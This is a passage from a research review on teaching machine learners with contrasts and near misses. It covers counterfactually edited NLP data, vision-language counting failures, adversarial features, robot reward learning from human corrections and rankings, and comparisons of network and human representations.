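The word-count model trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of praise and "horror" as a sign of dislike. When the editors reversed a review's sentiment but kept these words, the model's accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Adding the edited reviews to the training data largely fixed this, because each unedited word then appeared under both labels and no longer predicted either.

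This result supports the use of contrasts, and it also shows that a teacher can sometimes control extra features without knowing about them. A teacher who edits a copy of a text, unlike one who photographs a mug twice, keeps everything else fixed, including words whose influence on the model she has never thought about.

The edits also helped with other kinds of text. BERT did better when trained on a mix of original and edited reviews than on the same number of original reviews alone, by 5.1 percentage points on Amazon product reviews, 3.6 on Twitter posts and 4.1 on Yelp reviews. Most of the other models also improved.

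BERT needed the contrasts much less than the word-count model did. Trained on the same 1,707 original reviews, it already classified 82.2% of the edited ones correctly, possibly because its earlier training had given it features closer to the editors' own. Some of the edits also relied on cues that a simpler model might not register. For example, an editor could suggest sarcasm by putting quotation marks around a word of praise, but a model that discards punctuation has no feature for those marks.

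Kaushik and colleagues ran a second experiment on *natural language inference*, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first sentence says that students are in a lecture hall, "students are indoors" follows and "students are on the soccer field" contradicts it. A well-known flaw of SNLI, the standard collection of such pairs, is that a network that reads only the second sentence can get 69% of the labels right, because the people who wrote the sentences had habits that reveal the label. Training on data that included edited pairs, in which the same second sentence had several different labels, removed much of this shortcut, and a network of this kind scored only 44%.

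### What the editors left unchanged

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested whether the edited inference data helps a model on new text. They trained one version of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on the 8,300 original and edited pairs, and another on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs. They then tested both on MNLI, a collection for the same task that draws on ten sources of text. The version trained on the edited data did no better. Adding the edited pairs to the 1,700 originals did improve results, but adding an equal number of ordinary pairs improved them as much.

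Minimal edits give the learner controlled comparisons, but Huang and colleagues point out that the learner then sees less of the language in each new example. The edited set contained 42,500 different four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary set.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, found a more specific problem, which is that a network may learn to ignore features that editors rarely change. For example, if a picture's caption says that a lady stands next to her two children, who are eating a pizza, then the statement "the two children are eating something" follows. An editor can make the statement contradict the caption by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would work just as well, but if the editors mostly change verbs, the network may learn to ignore numbers.

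Joshi and He show how this happens in a simple mathematical model. Suppose that the verb and the number both affect the label, while a third feature correlates with it only by accident. An edit to the verb flips the label and leaves the other two features unchanged. In the combined data, the number and the accidental feature therefore appear equally often with both labels, and a model fitted by least squares gives both a weight of zero, so the useful feature is lost along with the misleading one.

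If the edits cover too little of the useful information, the model is worse than one trained without edits. Joshi and He put the threshold at about 77% when the useful and accidental features are equally strong overall, but a direct calculation from their stated assumptions gives 50%. Let *a* be the share of the useful signal that the edits cover, measured by squared length. The mean squared difference from the ideal model's output is 1/6 without edits and (1 − *a*)/(2(1 + *a*)) with them, and these are equal when *a* is one half. With either threshold, editing one feature out of many would make the model worse than not editing.

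Winston's program would not have treated the unchanged features in a near miss as irrelevant. A near miss shows that those features are not *sufficient* for a "yes", but they may still matter. When the uprights touched, the program added a rule against contact and kept the rest of its description. A network that fits all its weights to correlations has no separate description to preserve in this way, so the teacher has to provide contrasts for every feature that matters.

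To test this on real data, Joshi and He sorted the edits to SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, with 1,400 examples in every training set. The table shows accuracy on four types of edit, averaged over five runs.

| Training examples | Tested on replaced words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on changed numbers | Tested on negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unedited pairs only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 74.4% | 69.3% |
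| replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 69.9% | 66.0% |
| inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 66.3% | 55.0% |
| replaced phrases | 77.1% | 76.4% | 71.3% | 66.8% |

Training on replaced or inserted words helped with the same type of edit and made the network worse at the others. Some of these averages varied by several points between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain. The pattern was weaker in BoolQ, a collection of yes-or-no questions about passages of text, where training with replaced words improved accuracy on changed numbers from 61.0% to 70.8%.

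In the first row of the table, RoBERTa did better on changed numbers after ordinary training than after training on any of the three kinds of contrast. It must therefore have been able to register numbers, and the contrasts taught it to rely on them less. This part of the failure comes from poor coverage rather than a missing feature, and could occur even if the teacher and the learner had identical vocabularies. Accuracy on MNLI rose when Joshi and He included more types of edit while keeping the number of examples fixed, as we would expect if coverage was the problem.

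Another part of the failure looks like a mismatch of features. An editor adds "not" to a sentence to change what it claims, but a network can learn to predict the label from the word itself, treating "not" as a sign of contradiction. Joshi and He found that training on edited data strengthened this association. On test sentences that ended with "and false is not true", which leaves the meaning unchanged, accuracy was 49.6% after training on edited data and 57.5% after training on the same amount of unedited data. Huang and colleagues saw a similar drop.

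*NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022) provides some further support for the importance of coverage. Its edits came from a language model that could change more of the text than human editors did. In most tests on other kinds of text, training on these edits worked better than training on the human edits to film reviews. Training on the human edits still worked better for tests that people had also written by minimal editing.

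These experiments show that a large set of near misses can improve a learner's use of the features that vary and reduce its use of those that don't. All of them used hundreds or thousands of pairs, so they don't measure how much a network learns from a single pair.

### Pictures that an encoder confuses

A language model at least receives the same words as the person who edited the text, but a network given a picture may lose the teacher's distinction before it begins to answer the question. Systems that answer questions about pictures typically have an *image encoder*, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, and a language model that uses those numbers to write an answer. In 2023 most open systems took their encoder from CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. A caption might mention a dog without saying which way it faces, so recording the direction would have been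 less useful for matching.

Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, searched two large image collections for pairs that CLIP encoded almost identically but DINOv2, an encoder trained on pictures without captions, did not. They kept pairs whose cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.95 for CLIP and below 0.6 for DINOv2. They then wrote simple questions about 150 of these pairs, such as whether a dog faces left or right.

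People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly. The researchers gave a system credit only if it was right about both pictures in a pair, which guessing would achieve 25% of the time. GPT-4V, the best system tested in late 2023, scored 38.7%. Most of the others scored below 25%. A system that gives the same answer for both pictures gets no credit, so a score far below chance suggests the system is treating the two pictures as the same.

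These systems are now outdated, but the experiments are still useful because they tried to find which component was at fault. Tong and colleagues blamed the encoder. They sorted the questions into nine kinds, such as orientation, counting and viewpoint, and found that two open systems built on CLIP tended to do badly on the same kinds as CLIP itself. Larger CLIP-type encoders improved on only two of the nine, colour and the state of objects.

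They then added DINOv2's features to LLaVA, one of the open systems. LLaVA's score on the pairs rose from 5.5% to 18.7% when three quarters of the combined features came from DINOv2, but it became worse at following instructions. Another way of combining the two encoders raised the score to 16.7% without this decline. The researchers had chosen the pairs because DINOv2 could distinguish the images in each, which might exaggerate its benefit. But another encoder, which had not been used to choose the pairs, improved a later version of LLaVA almost as much as DINOv2 did.

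This supports the view that CLIP was missing some features or represented them only faintly, but that does not explain the whole failure. Two vectors of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.95 are still 0.32 apart, and a later stage could in principle amplify that difference. And when the researchers added DINOv2 to the newer LLaVA, its score rose only from 24.7% to 28.0%, little better than chance, even though it now had an encoder that clearly distinguished every pair. DINOv2 may have been responding to something other than what the questions were about, or the language model may have had the relevant information and not used it.

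### Animals with an extra leg

Later tests give more support to that second possibility. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) altered one detail of familiar things and asked models to count. They used dogs with five legs, birds with three, an Adidas logo with four stripes, and flags with one star or stripe too many or too few. They also tested chessboards, optical illusions and patterned grids. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

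The five models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and only 2.12% for animal legs. About three quarters of their answers would have been right for the familiar version. Asked whether a five-legged puma was "an animal with 4 legs", they often said yes. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark.

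To a person, the altered picture differs from the original in almost only one feature. The models could have failed because they did not represent the extra leg, or because they represented it but still answered from general knowledge. Vo and colleagues tested this with a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that takes an encoder's output as its input. The probe recovered the number of legs with 95.26% accuracy. This is good evidence that vision encoders can represent the difference in an easily readable form, and that a later part of the system fails to use it.

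The probe provides only indirect evidence about the five models, because it needs access to an encoder's internal values and the models' makers do not publish them. A probe might also detect traces that the editing software left in the altered pictures rather than the number of legs.

In a second test, which did include the five models, Vo and colleagues removed or substantially changed the background but left the altered object in place. Average accuracy rose from 17.05% to 38.14%, so the models could extract at least some of the details they had been getting wrong. The results on the patterned grids suggest that memorised facts were not the only cause of the errors. These grids were new designs in which one cell broke the pattern, and the models often gave the number that would have fitted the pattern.

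Vo and colleagues also tried something close to a near-miss lesson by showing the models examples of altered animals, such as pumas with five legs, before asking about new pictures. This did not help, and the output of some reasoning models included doubts about whether the examples were valid. Telling the models to double-check, or to rely only on the picture, made little difference. If the probe is a fair guide to what these models register, a learner can have the teacher's feature, see examples that differ in it, and still not apply the lesson.

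Two models trained specifically to count did better, averaging 36.02%. Vo and colleagues report that GPT-5 and Grok-4, both released in 2025, performed about as poorly as the original five. All of these models have since had successors, so neither the 2023 nor the 2025 scores show what current systems get wrong. However, the distinction between registering a detail and using it does not depend on any particular model's score.

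### Changes that only the network registers

So far the teacher has noticed a difference that the network missed or ignored. The reverse happens with *adversarial examples*, which are pictures altered too slightly for people to notice but enough for the network to assign them to a different class.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that many adversarial examples arise from patterns in ordinary image collections that predict the label very well but are fragile and incomprehensible to people. On their account, a network that learns these patterns is responding to real regularities in its data. In the terms used here, the patterns are extra features in the learner's vocabulary, and an adversarial example is a contrast that the teacher's vocabulary cannot express.

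Researchers have trained new networks on altered pictures. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be changed imperceptibly so that an existing network classifies it as a cat, and then labelled "cat". To a person, a collection of such pictures looks mislabelled. But *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which reviews these experiments, explains that a new network trained only on such pictures classified ordinary photographs well. The new network must have learned from features that people could not see.

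In one version of the experiment, only the imperceptible features predicted the new labels. In another, the visible features also predicted them, but in a way that would be misleading for ordinary pictures. The network still learned the useful imperceptible features. The researchers also tried removing these features from the training pictures. The resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures, so the features had been helping with classification.

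These experiments make it easier than most of the others to tell whether a network uses a feature or only registers it. A network trained on apparently mislabelled photographs could not have learned to classify ordinary ones unless it both registered the features invisible to people and relied on them.

The boundary between the two vocabularies is not always sharp. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes a study in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image. For most of the images, their guesses were correct at a rate well above chance. Some of the features may therefore be faint or unfamiliar to people rather than missing.

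Not every adversarial example reveals a feature of the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that use predictive patterns from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one set of trained weights. The predictive patterns are probably the more persistent problem for a teacher, because another network trained on the same data is likely to learn them too, whereas retraining may remove a blind spot.

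Such features also limit the advantage of editing a copy. Replacing a word leaves the rest of the text unchanged, but image-generating software used to move a mug off its coaster may change pixels all over the picture. The person making the edit can't check by eye that the mug's position is the only difference the network will detect.

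## Studies of people teaching goals to robots

Someone who wants a robot to put mugs on coasters usually can't retrain its vision system on thousands of edited pictures. But a robot in the same room can learn from the person pushing its arm, guiding it through the task or answering its questions, and any of these might reveal a feature that two photographs don't.

### How a push changes the reward

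The robots in these studies mostly learn a goal by *inverse reinforcement learning*, inferring a reward function from a person's behaviour. The reward is often a weighted sum of features, as in the model of Haug and colleagues, and the robot looks for weights that make the person's behaviour probable. To calculate this probability, the robot's model assumes that people tend to choose good paths but sometimes make mistakes. The probability of a path is proportional to e^(β*R*), where *R* is the path's reward and β represents how reliably the person chooses well. If one path earns 1 more than another, β = 2 makes it about seven times as likely, while β = 0 makes the two equally likely.

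Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, apply this to corrections. In their main example, a robot arm is carrying coffee over a laptop and a person pushes the arm aside. The robot compares its planned path with the one the push produces, and adjusts its weights to favour the second. It changes only the weight of the feature that differs most between the two paths, because earlier research found that people more easily correct one feature at a time. This resembles Winston's way of learning from a near miss.

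Suppose the robot has features for the height of its hand and the tilt of the cup, but none for distance from the laptop. The person pushes the arm 30 centimetres sideways and accidentally lifts it four centimetres. The sideways movement changes neither of the robot's features, so the robot treats the push as a correction to its hand's height. Next time it carries the coffee a little higher, but still over the laptop.

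Bobu and colleagues' robot has a safeguard against this. The robot estimates β as well as the weights, and if no weights make the push look like a sensible choice, the estimate of β falls. If it falls below a threshold, the robot treats the push as a sign of a missing feature and asks for help.

But a low β could also mean that the person is clumsy. Bobu, Peng and colleagues (2024) say in *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* that missing features are still hard to tell from human error, especially with inexperienced users. The safeguard also works only when the robot's features fail to explain the input. In the mug photographs, "no cork is showing" explains both labels perfectly, so a robot that can see the cork would have no reason to ask.

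### What to build in and what to learn

*Aligning Human and Robot Representations* reviews more than 100 papers and describes the general problem behind the coffee example. A person and a robot observe the same scene through different senses and extract different features. The person chooses a push or a demonstration based on her features, but the robot interprets it as if she had used the robot's. When the two sets of features differ, the robot may learn the wrong reward.

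The survey defines alignment by a formula:

alignment = −(recovery error) − λ × (number of robot features)

We find the recovery error by multiplying the robot's features by the matrix that best reproduces the person's features, then adding up the squared differences over all situations. Allowing only a matrix, instead of any function, ensures that the person's features are easy to recover. The second term penalises extra features, which might correlate with the goal by accident. The designer chooses λ, the size of the penalty.

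Among the mug robots from the mathematical models, the one without the coaster feature has a recovery error of about 2.67 over the eight scenes that the person's three features allow. The error is 2 for the robot with only the sum and 0 for the robot with the sum and the difference. The last robot scores −3λ, the same as it would with the person's own three features. Like teaching risk, this measure doesn't distinguish a mixed vocabulary from a shared one if the mixture keeps all the information. So two agents can be perfectly aligned by this definition and still count different numbers of changes in a near miss.

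The formula penalizes an extra feature such as visible cork by only another λ, whether or not the feature is likely to mislead the robot. If λ is above 2.67, the formula ranks the robot that can't represent the goal above one that has all the person's features.

The survey's main practical point is the trade-off between hand-written features and raw sensor data. Hand-written features are few and easy to interpret, and a robot can learn their weights from little data, but nobody can list in advance everything a user might care about. A robot that learns directly from camera images or joint positions starts with all the information its sensors provide, but it may need thousands of demonstrations for each task, and it can come to rely on accidental patterns that disappear in a new kitchen.

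Designers can also train a network on a substitute task, such as predicting the next image, and use the features it learns. This takes little effort from users, but the network may not learn the features they care about, and someone still has to choose a suitable task. The survey concludes that better alignment always takes more human effort, though designers can choose where to apply it.

The survey found only three papers that measured this, and some of the survey's authors wrote two of them. According to the survey, *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) found that features taught one at a time had about a third of the alignment error of raw observations, but about the same error when the taught features were noisy.

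### Demonstrating the missing feature

When the robot in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* detects that it lacks a feature, it asks for *feature traces*. To give a trace, the person moves the robot's arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she starts with the robot's hand above the laptop and moves the hand steadily away.

A trace contains much more information than a single contrast. The robot assumes that the feature decreases along the whole trace, so every pair of positions on it is a comparison. Traces averaged 39 positions in one experiment, and a trace of that length gives 741 comparisons. The robot also assumes that all traces start at about the same value and end at about the same value. It trains a small neural network to satisfy these conditions, adds the network's output to its list of features, and then returns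 to the original push, which it can now attribute to the laptop.

The method works best when the traces start at different heights and go in different directions, so that no irrelevant quantity decreases along all of them. The varied speakers in the "rock" and "lock" training served a similar purpose.

Bobu and colleagues had an expert use feature traces to teach six features on a real robot arm. They then compared this method with deep inverse reinforcement learning, in which a network learned the reward from complete demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot already had two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third that mattered. The network was given the same two features, and its demonstrations contained more positions than the traces did. The rewards learned from feature traces were still closer to the true rewards at every amount of data.

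Twelve users then taught a simulated arm three features, giving ten traces for each: distance from the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person. The users' features had errors much closer to those of the expert's features than to those of an untrained network. The difference in error between users and expert was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but with 12 people this doesn't show that they taught equally well. Rewards built on the users' features were more accurate than the baseline's, even though the baseline had expert demonstrations from the real robot.

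However, the users did only part of the teaching. The researchers told them which feature to teach, and an expert provided the corrections that showed the robot how to combine the new feature with the old ones. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether people can teach a feature they know only implicitly. All 12 users had a technical background, and 11 were men.

The researchers also had to select the robot's inputs. These included the positions of its joints and the surrounding objects, and the orientation of its hand. Training on positions and orientations together was "surprisingly difficult" because of accidental correlations, so the researchers used only positions for some features and only orientation for others. In doing so, they had already narrowed down where the missing feature could be found.

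### Asking which behaviours are alike

People can't always name the features they use. Bobu, Liu and colleagues (*SIRL*, 2023) therefore show a person three robot movements and ask which two are most similar. Two movements that look different may both keep a cup upright and away from a laptop, and someone who cares about those things should pair them. A network learns to describe each movement by a short list of numbers, so that the lists for the chosen pair are close together and the list for the third movement is further away.

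Goodman would have objected that "similar" means nothing until we say in what respect things are similar. SIRL lets the person decide this, and she is meant to use the features that matter to her across many tasks.

The researchers began with a simulated person who judged similarity by four features. In one test, a simulated arm made movements of 21 steps, each described by 97 numbers. After 1,000 answers, SIRL's descriptions predicted the four features better than those of any baseline, and led to more accurate predictions of preferences. The baselines included networks trained to reconstruct the movements and networks trained on the preferences of one or several simulated people. With only 100 answers, SIRL was no better than an untrained network at predicting preferences in the arm test. Surprisingly, an untrained network often did better than the networks trained on preferences. Those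 networks may have learned features only accidentally related to the goal.

In the user study, ten people answered 100 similarity questions each. The researchers trained one network on all the answers and compared it only with an untrained network, which had been the best realistic baseline in simulation. SIRL's descriptions were about twice as good at predicting the two features in the study. They also led to better predictions of individual preferences, including those of people whose similarity answers the network had not been trained on, but the improvement in preference predictions was much smaller than in simulation.

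Bobu and colleagues explain why. Some people found the three-dimensional movements hard to judge on a flat screen, and some struggled to weigh one feature against the other. The researchers had also explained both features beforehand, so they had "almost 'engineered'" the vocabulary they were trying to recover.

SIRL also uses straight-line distance, so a network that represents a suitably scaled sum and difference of two features gives exactly the same similarity answers as one that represents the features separately. More answers can't distinguish the two networks, so the robot could still misread a near miss.

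The questions are harder to answer when several important features change at once. Bobu and colleagues suggest that the robot could build its description gradually and choose later questions to focus on particular features. The robot would then give the person something like single-feature contrasts, based on its current estimate of her vocabulary.

### Ranking videos before learning the reward

Tian, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to You?*, work with camera images, where a robot can learn many more irrelevant details. The usual way to learn from preferences is to train a network to predict a reward directly from the image. Their method, RAPL, instead uses all the preference data to train the robot's visual features, then derives the reward from those features.

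In RAPL, a person ranks three videos from best to worst. RAPL then adjusts the visual features so that the second-best video is closer to the best one than the worst video is. It measures the distance between two videos by matching their frames in the way that makes the total difference between matched frames smallest. Once the features are trained, the robot gets a higher reward the more closely its frames match those of a good demonstration.

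In the first tests, a simulated robot had to push objects into a goal area. The simulated user wanted it to avoid an off-limits zone in one task, and to push two objects together instead of one at a time in the other. With RAPL trained on 150 ranked triplets, the robot succeeded in the avoidance task about as often as it did with the true reward, and it did better in the grouping task than with the other learned rewards. One baseline used the same 150 triplets to predict scores directly from images. Another learned from 500 demonstrations to estimate how far a task had progressed. Both gave high scores to some behaviour that the user disliked.

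These tests isolate the effect of the reward because the part of the robot that chose its actions received the exact positions of the objects instead of images. They don't show that the robot could have seen everything it needed. RAPL also changed only the last layer of a vision network already trained on photographs. It could select and recombine features from the earlier layers, but no ranking could restore a distinction those layers had discarded.

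*Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (Tian, Wu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to a real robot arm with three tasks: picking up a bag of crisps, picking up a cup and putting a fork in a bowl. The robot had learned to grasp the bag by squeezing the middle, but the user wanted it to hold the edges so that the crisps would stay intact. The researchers used 20 human rankings to train the visual features. They then used the resulting reward to generate many artificial rankings, and adjusted the robot's behaviour with those. They report needing a fifth as much human preference data as they would have otherwise, which matters because collecting 200 rankings for one task took about a day.

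### Letting a language model name the difference

All of these methods need at least several examples from people. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people care about, so it might identify the relevant feature from one contrast. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea in a method called ALGAE.

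The robot first finds the best path according to the features it already has. ALGAE gives GPT-4o this path and the person's demonstration as lists of coordinates, with a description of the task and the surroundings. GPT-4o then proposes one feature that explains what the demonstration did better and writes code to calculate it. The robot adds the feature, learns new weights from the demonstrations and plans again. If its behaviour is still too different from the person's, it repeats the process.

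This resembles Barnwell's version of a near miss, which depends on the learner's current model. The negative example is the robot's own best attempt. Since that attempt already does well on the features the robot has, what remains to be explained is likely to involve a feature the robot lacks. But the two paths may differ in many coordinates, and the language model has to identify which difference matters.

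Peng and colleagues tested ALGAE in small grids and with a simulated arm carrying a coffee mug. The table shows how it performed when the relevant object had moved since the demonstration. Scores range from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. In two of the comparisons, a language model did not see the contrast. It proposed only features in one, and both features and weights in the other.

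| What the robot had to discover | ALGAE | Features guessed without contrast | Features and weights guessed without contrast | Learning from raw data | Random path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| avoid the stove (grid) | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| avoid the lava (grid) | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| visit the water (grid) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| keep away from the laptop (arm) | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
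| stay close to the table (arm) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| keep the mug upright (arm) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| keep away from the person (arm) | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.38 |

The contrast clearly helped in the grids and with the laptop. It made little difference for keeping away from the person, where guessing the features and weights worked about as well. The language models that guessed without a contrast tended to propose many irrelevant features, which was a bigger problem in three tasks with a real four-legged robot in a cluttered room. ALGAE did better than guessing there too, after three demonstrations of each task.

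ALGAE was not tested in a user study, and the researchers used the true features to decide whether the robot's behaviour was close enough to the demonstration. A real robot would not have access to these, so it would need another way to decide when to stop looking for features. ALGAE also built its features from positions and rotations the robot already recorded. The arm had no feature for "distance from the laptop", but it had the coordinates of its hand and of the laptop. The new feature combined existing elements, as Winston's "arch" did.

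A language model can also be wrong about the person. Peng and colleagues say that the method works only if the model's expectations match the behaviour the user wants. Newer models may guess better, but even a very good one may lack the information it needs when someone has an unusual reason for a choice.

Peng, Bobu and colleagues (2024), in *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction*, deal with some of these cases by letting the robot ask the user. Suppose a user demonstrates "throw away the can" in two rooms and takes a different kind of path in the second, which contains a laptop. GPT-4 is given the objects in each room and the fact that the user's behaviour changed in a way the instruction doesn't explain. It lists possible reasons, such as avoiding electronics, with a probability for each. If no reason stands out, the robot asks the user. This should help with a request such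 as "pick up my favourite object", but the robot won't ask when GPT-4 is confident in a wrong guess.

A vision-language model could supply the features directly from pictures, but it might describe what is usually true instead of what a picture shows. Vo and colleagues found that such models often made this error with pictures of five-legged animals. A model could similarly describe a mug as being on its coaster when it isn't, because mugs usually are.

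### When the demonstrator misses a shortcut

In the cases so far, the robot lacked something that the person uses. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, studied the reverse, in which the demonstrator overlooks something that the learner detects. Their experiment used demonstrations rather than near misses, but it shows how a difference in vocabulary can lead a learner to the wrong goal.

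The demonstrators were simulated people walking through mazes towards a pink goal or a yellow one. Blue blocks stood in the way, and some had light blue notches that a person could walk through. Some demonstrators used the notches, while others treated each block as solid. In the hardest scenario, the demonstrator preferred pink but ignored the notches. Pink seemed reachable in only one of three mazes, so the demonstrator went to yellow in the other two.

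A standard learner, which assumed that the demonstrator was planning with the real maze in mind, confidently inferred that yellow was the preferred goal. A joint model, which considered both what the demonstrator wanted and whether they understood notches, correctly inferred pink. In the other three scenarios, both models inferred the right preference.

Rane and colleagues also showed the paths to 100 people. In the hardest scenario, 70% of them identified the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the others. Their judgements correlated more closely with the joint model (0.97) than with the standard one (0.76), although each correlation is based on only four scenarios. The instructions had explained that some people might not be paying attention to the notches, so the result shows that people can take a demonstrator's understanding into account when told that it matters, but not how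 often they would think of this themselves.

Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much reward a learner could lose by ignoring the demonstrator's understanding. This limit is proportional to the difference between the real maze and the one the demonstrator has in mind, multiplied by γ/(1 − γ)², where γ is the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The multiplier is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when it is 0.99, so the limit rises quickly as later rewards count for more.

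The joint model had an easier task than a household robot would. The researchers programmed it with the two possible ways of understanding a maze, so it only had to choose between them. They acknowledge that real settings contain far more features and that this simple model would not be enough there.

### Which remedies would help with the mug

Feature traces would be a good remedy for the robot that lists objects but not the relations between them. The robot would learn from the contradictory labels that something is missing. The person could then start with the mug in the middle of the coaster and slide it away in several directions. She would not need to inspect the robot's features, but she would need to know that the coaster was the reason for her labels and be able to demonstrate it. The robot would also need sensors that can locate both objects.

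Similarity questions and video rankings require less of her, because she could do both without knowing what the robot lacks or being able to say why she prefers one scene to another. But the robot might need hundreds of similarity answers, or a few dozen rankings if its vision network already captures the mug's position. Someone would also have to make sure the examples included mugs on and off coasters.

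A language model is the remedy most likely to work from the original pair. Given accurate descriptions of the two scenes, it would probably suggest the distance between mug and coaster, because people often put mugs on coasters. The robot would then learn the goal in one step, but only if the language model already had the person's feature and rated it as likely to matter, so this case is consistent with the weak claim that one-step learning needs a shared vocabulary beforehand.

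None of these methods reliably establishes whether visible cork matters to the person. Sliding the mug away exposes the cork, so feature traces could teach the wrong feature. Similarity answers and rankings would fit either explanation unless one of the examples showed a coaster covered by something other than the mug. A language model might label the cork irrelevant, which would usually be correct. But if the person wanted to hide an ugly coaster, the model would probably ignore a feature that mattered.

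The maze study suggests another approach, which Rane and colleagues did not test. If the robot knew that the person had never thought of visible cork as a separate feature, it could infer that she probably wasn't using it to label the photographs. To do this, the robot would need a good model of which features people notice, as well as which ones they value.

How well any of this would work in a real home is uncertain. The tests involved only a few relevant features and short movements, with 21 steps for the simulated arm and five for the four-legged robot. Many of the "users" were computer programs that consistently applied the features the researchers had chosen. In the two studies where people taught features or judged similarity, the researchers first explained the relevant features to them. In the tests of missing features, the researchers usually knew what the robot lacked because they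 had left it out, but someone with a new household robot would have to find out which features it lacked.

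## How far the features of trained networks match human ones

Someone who doesn't know which features a robot lacks could try to find out. Researchers have two main ways to do this with a trained network. They can compare which things have similar representations in the network with which things a person considers similar, or they can search the numbers inside the network for individual features. If the features of trained networks largely match human ones, near misses could be a practical way to specify goals even for very capable systems.

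### Comparing what counts as similar

A network turns each picture or text into a *vector*, a list of numbers that can have thousands of entries. To compare two systems, researchers measure how similar every pair of items is within each one, then compare the two tables of similarities, usually summarizing the result as a single number. They can't compare two networks' vectors entry by entry, because the lists may differ in length and their entries have no common order. For people, the table comes from judgments about which things belong together.

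Such a number can't show whether the features match, because rotating a set of vectors leaves the distances between them unchanged. As with the similarity questions that robots can ask, even perfect agreement would show only that the network has the information a person uses about those items, possibly as mixed features. Perfect agreement also couldn't distinguish features that always occur together in the chosen items, such as visible cork and the mug's position.

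Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, tried to identify the dimensions behind human and network judgments rather than summarize their similarity in a single number. They used 4.7 million answers from people who had picked the odd one out from pictures of three objects, drawn from 1,854 kinds of object. They then generated 20 million answers from VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, by finding the two pictures in each trio whose vectors were most alike and treating the third as the odd one out.

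For each set of answers, the researchers looked for a short description of every object that would predict the choices. No object could have a negative value on any dimension, and most values had to be close to zero. These restrictions remove much of the freedom to rotate the axes, since a rotation usually makes some values negative or moves near-zero values away from zero. The axes still depend partly on the restrictions, which the researchers chose because they expected people to think of an object as having a few positive properties.

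The method found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. The two tables of similarities correlated at 0.55. The best-matched pair of dimensions correlated at 0.80, and the correlations declined gradually for the other pairs.

Most of the human dimensions concerned what kind of thing an object was, such as food or technology. More of the network's dimensions concerned appearance, such as roundness, or mixed the two, such as one for green, organic things. Even dimensions that seemed to match could differ in detail. The network's closest counterpart to the human "animal" dimension gave very low values to some animals and high values to cages and mesh. If a teacher removed the animal from a picture of one in a cage, the picture's value on that dimension might hardly change.

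The network and people often chose the same odd one out for different reasons. A teacher who tested the network only on such choices could easily conclude that it shared her vocabulary. Standard inspection methods, such as heat maps and computer-generated pictures, could also mislead her because they made the network's dimensions look coherent. The discrepancies became clear only when Mahner and colleagues compared those dimensions directly with human ones.

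VGG-16 is an old network, but the researchers also found more visual and mixed dimensions in four other networks than in people. The difference was smaller for CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions. Two experts from the laboratory judged which dimensions were visual without knowing which came from people, and they agreed about 82% of the time. An analysis that used a language model's text vectors instead of these ratings gave a similar result.

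Making a network larger may not remove the mismatch. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues, 2022) found that the size and design of vision networks had essentially no effect on how well they matched human judgments. The training data and the task mattered much more. The networks represented some human concepts well, including food and animals, but represented others poorly, such as royal or sports-related objects.

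They also partly corrected the mismatch with linear transformations, which use a matrix to mix and rescale a network's features. Transformations fitted to one set of human judgments substantially improved the match with two other sets. This suggests that the networks already had much of the relevant information but weighted or combined it differently, so the problem was closer to a mixed feature than a missing one.

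Muttenthaler and other colleagues took this further in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (*Nature*, 2025). They adjusted one network to fit human similarity judgments, used it to produce a much larger set of artificial judgments, and retrained other vision networks on those. The retrained networks matched people better and also performed better on some unfamiliar kinds of picture. This is encouraging for teachers because it repairs part of the vocabulary before any particular lesson. But the method relies on similarity judgments, so it has the same difficulty with rotated features, and somebody has to make sure the judgments include the distinctions that will matter later.

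### Taking features out of a network

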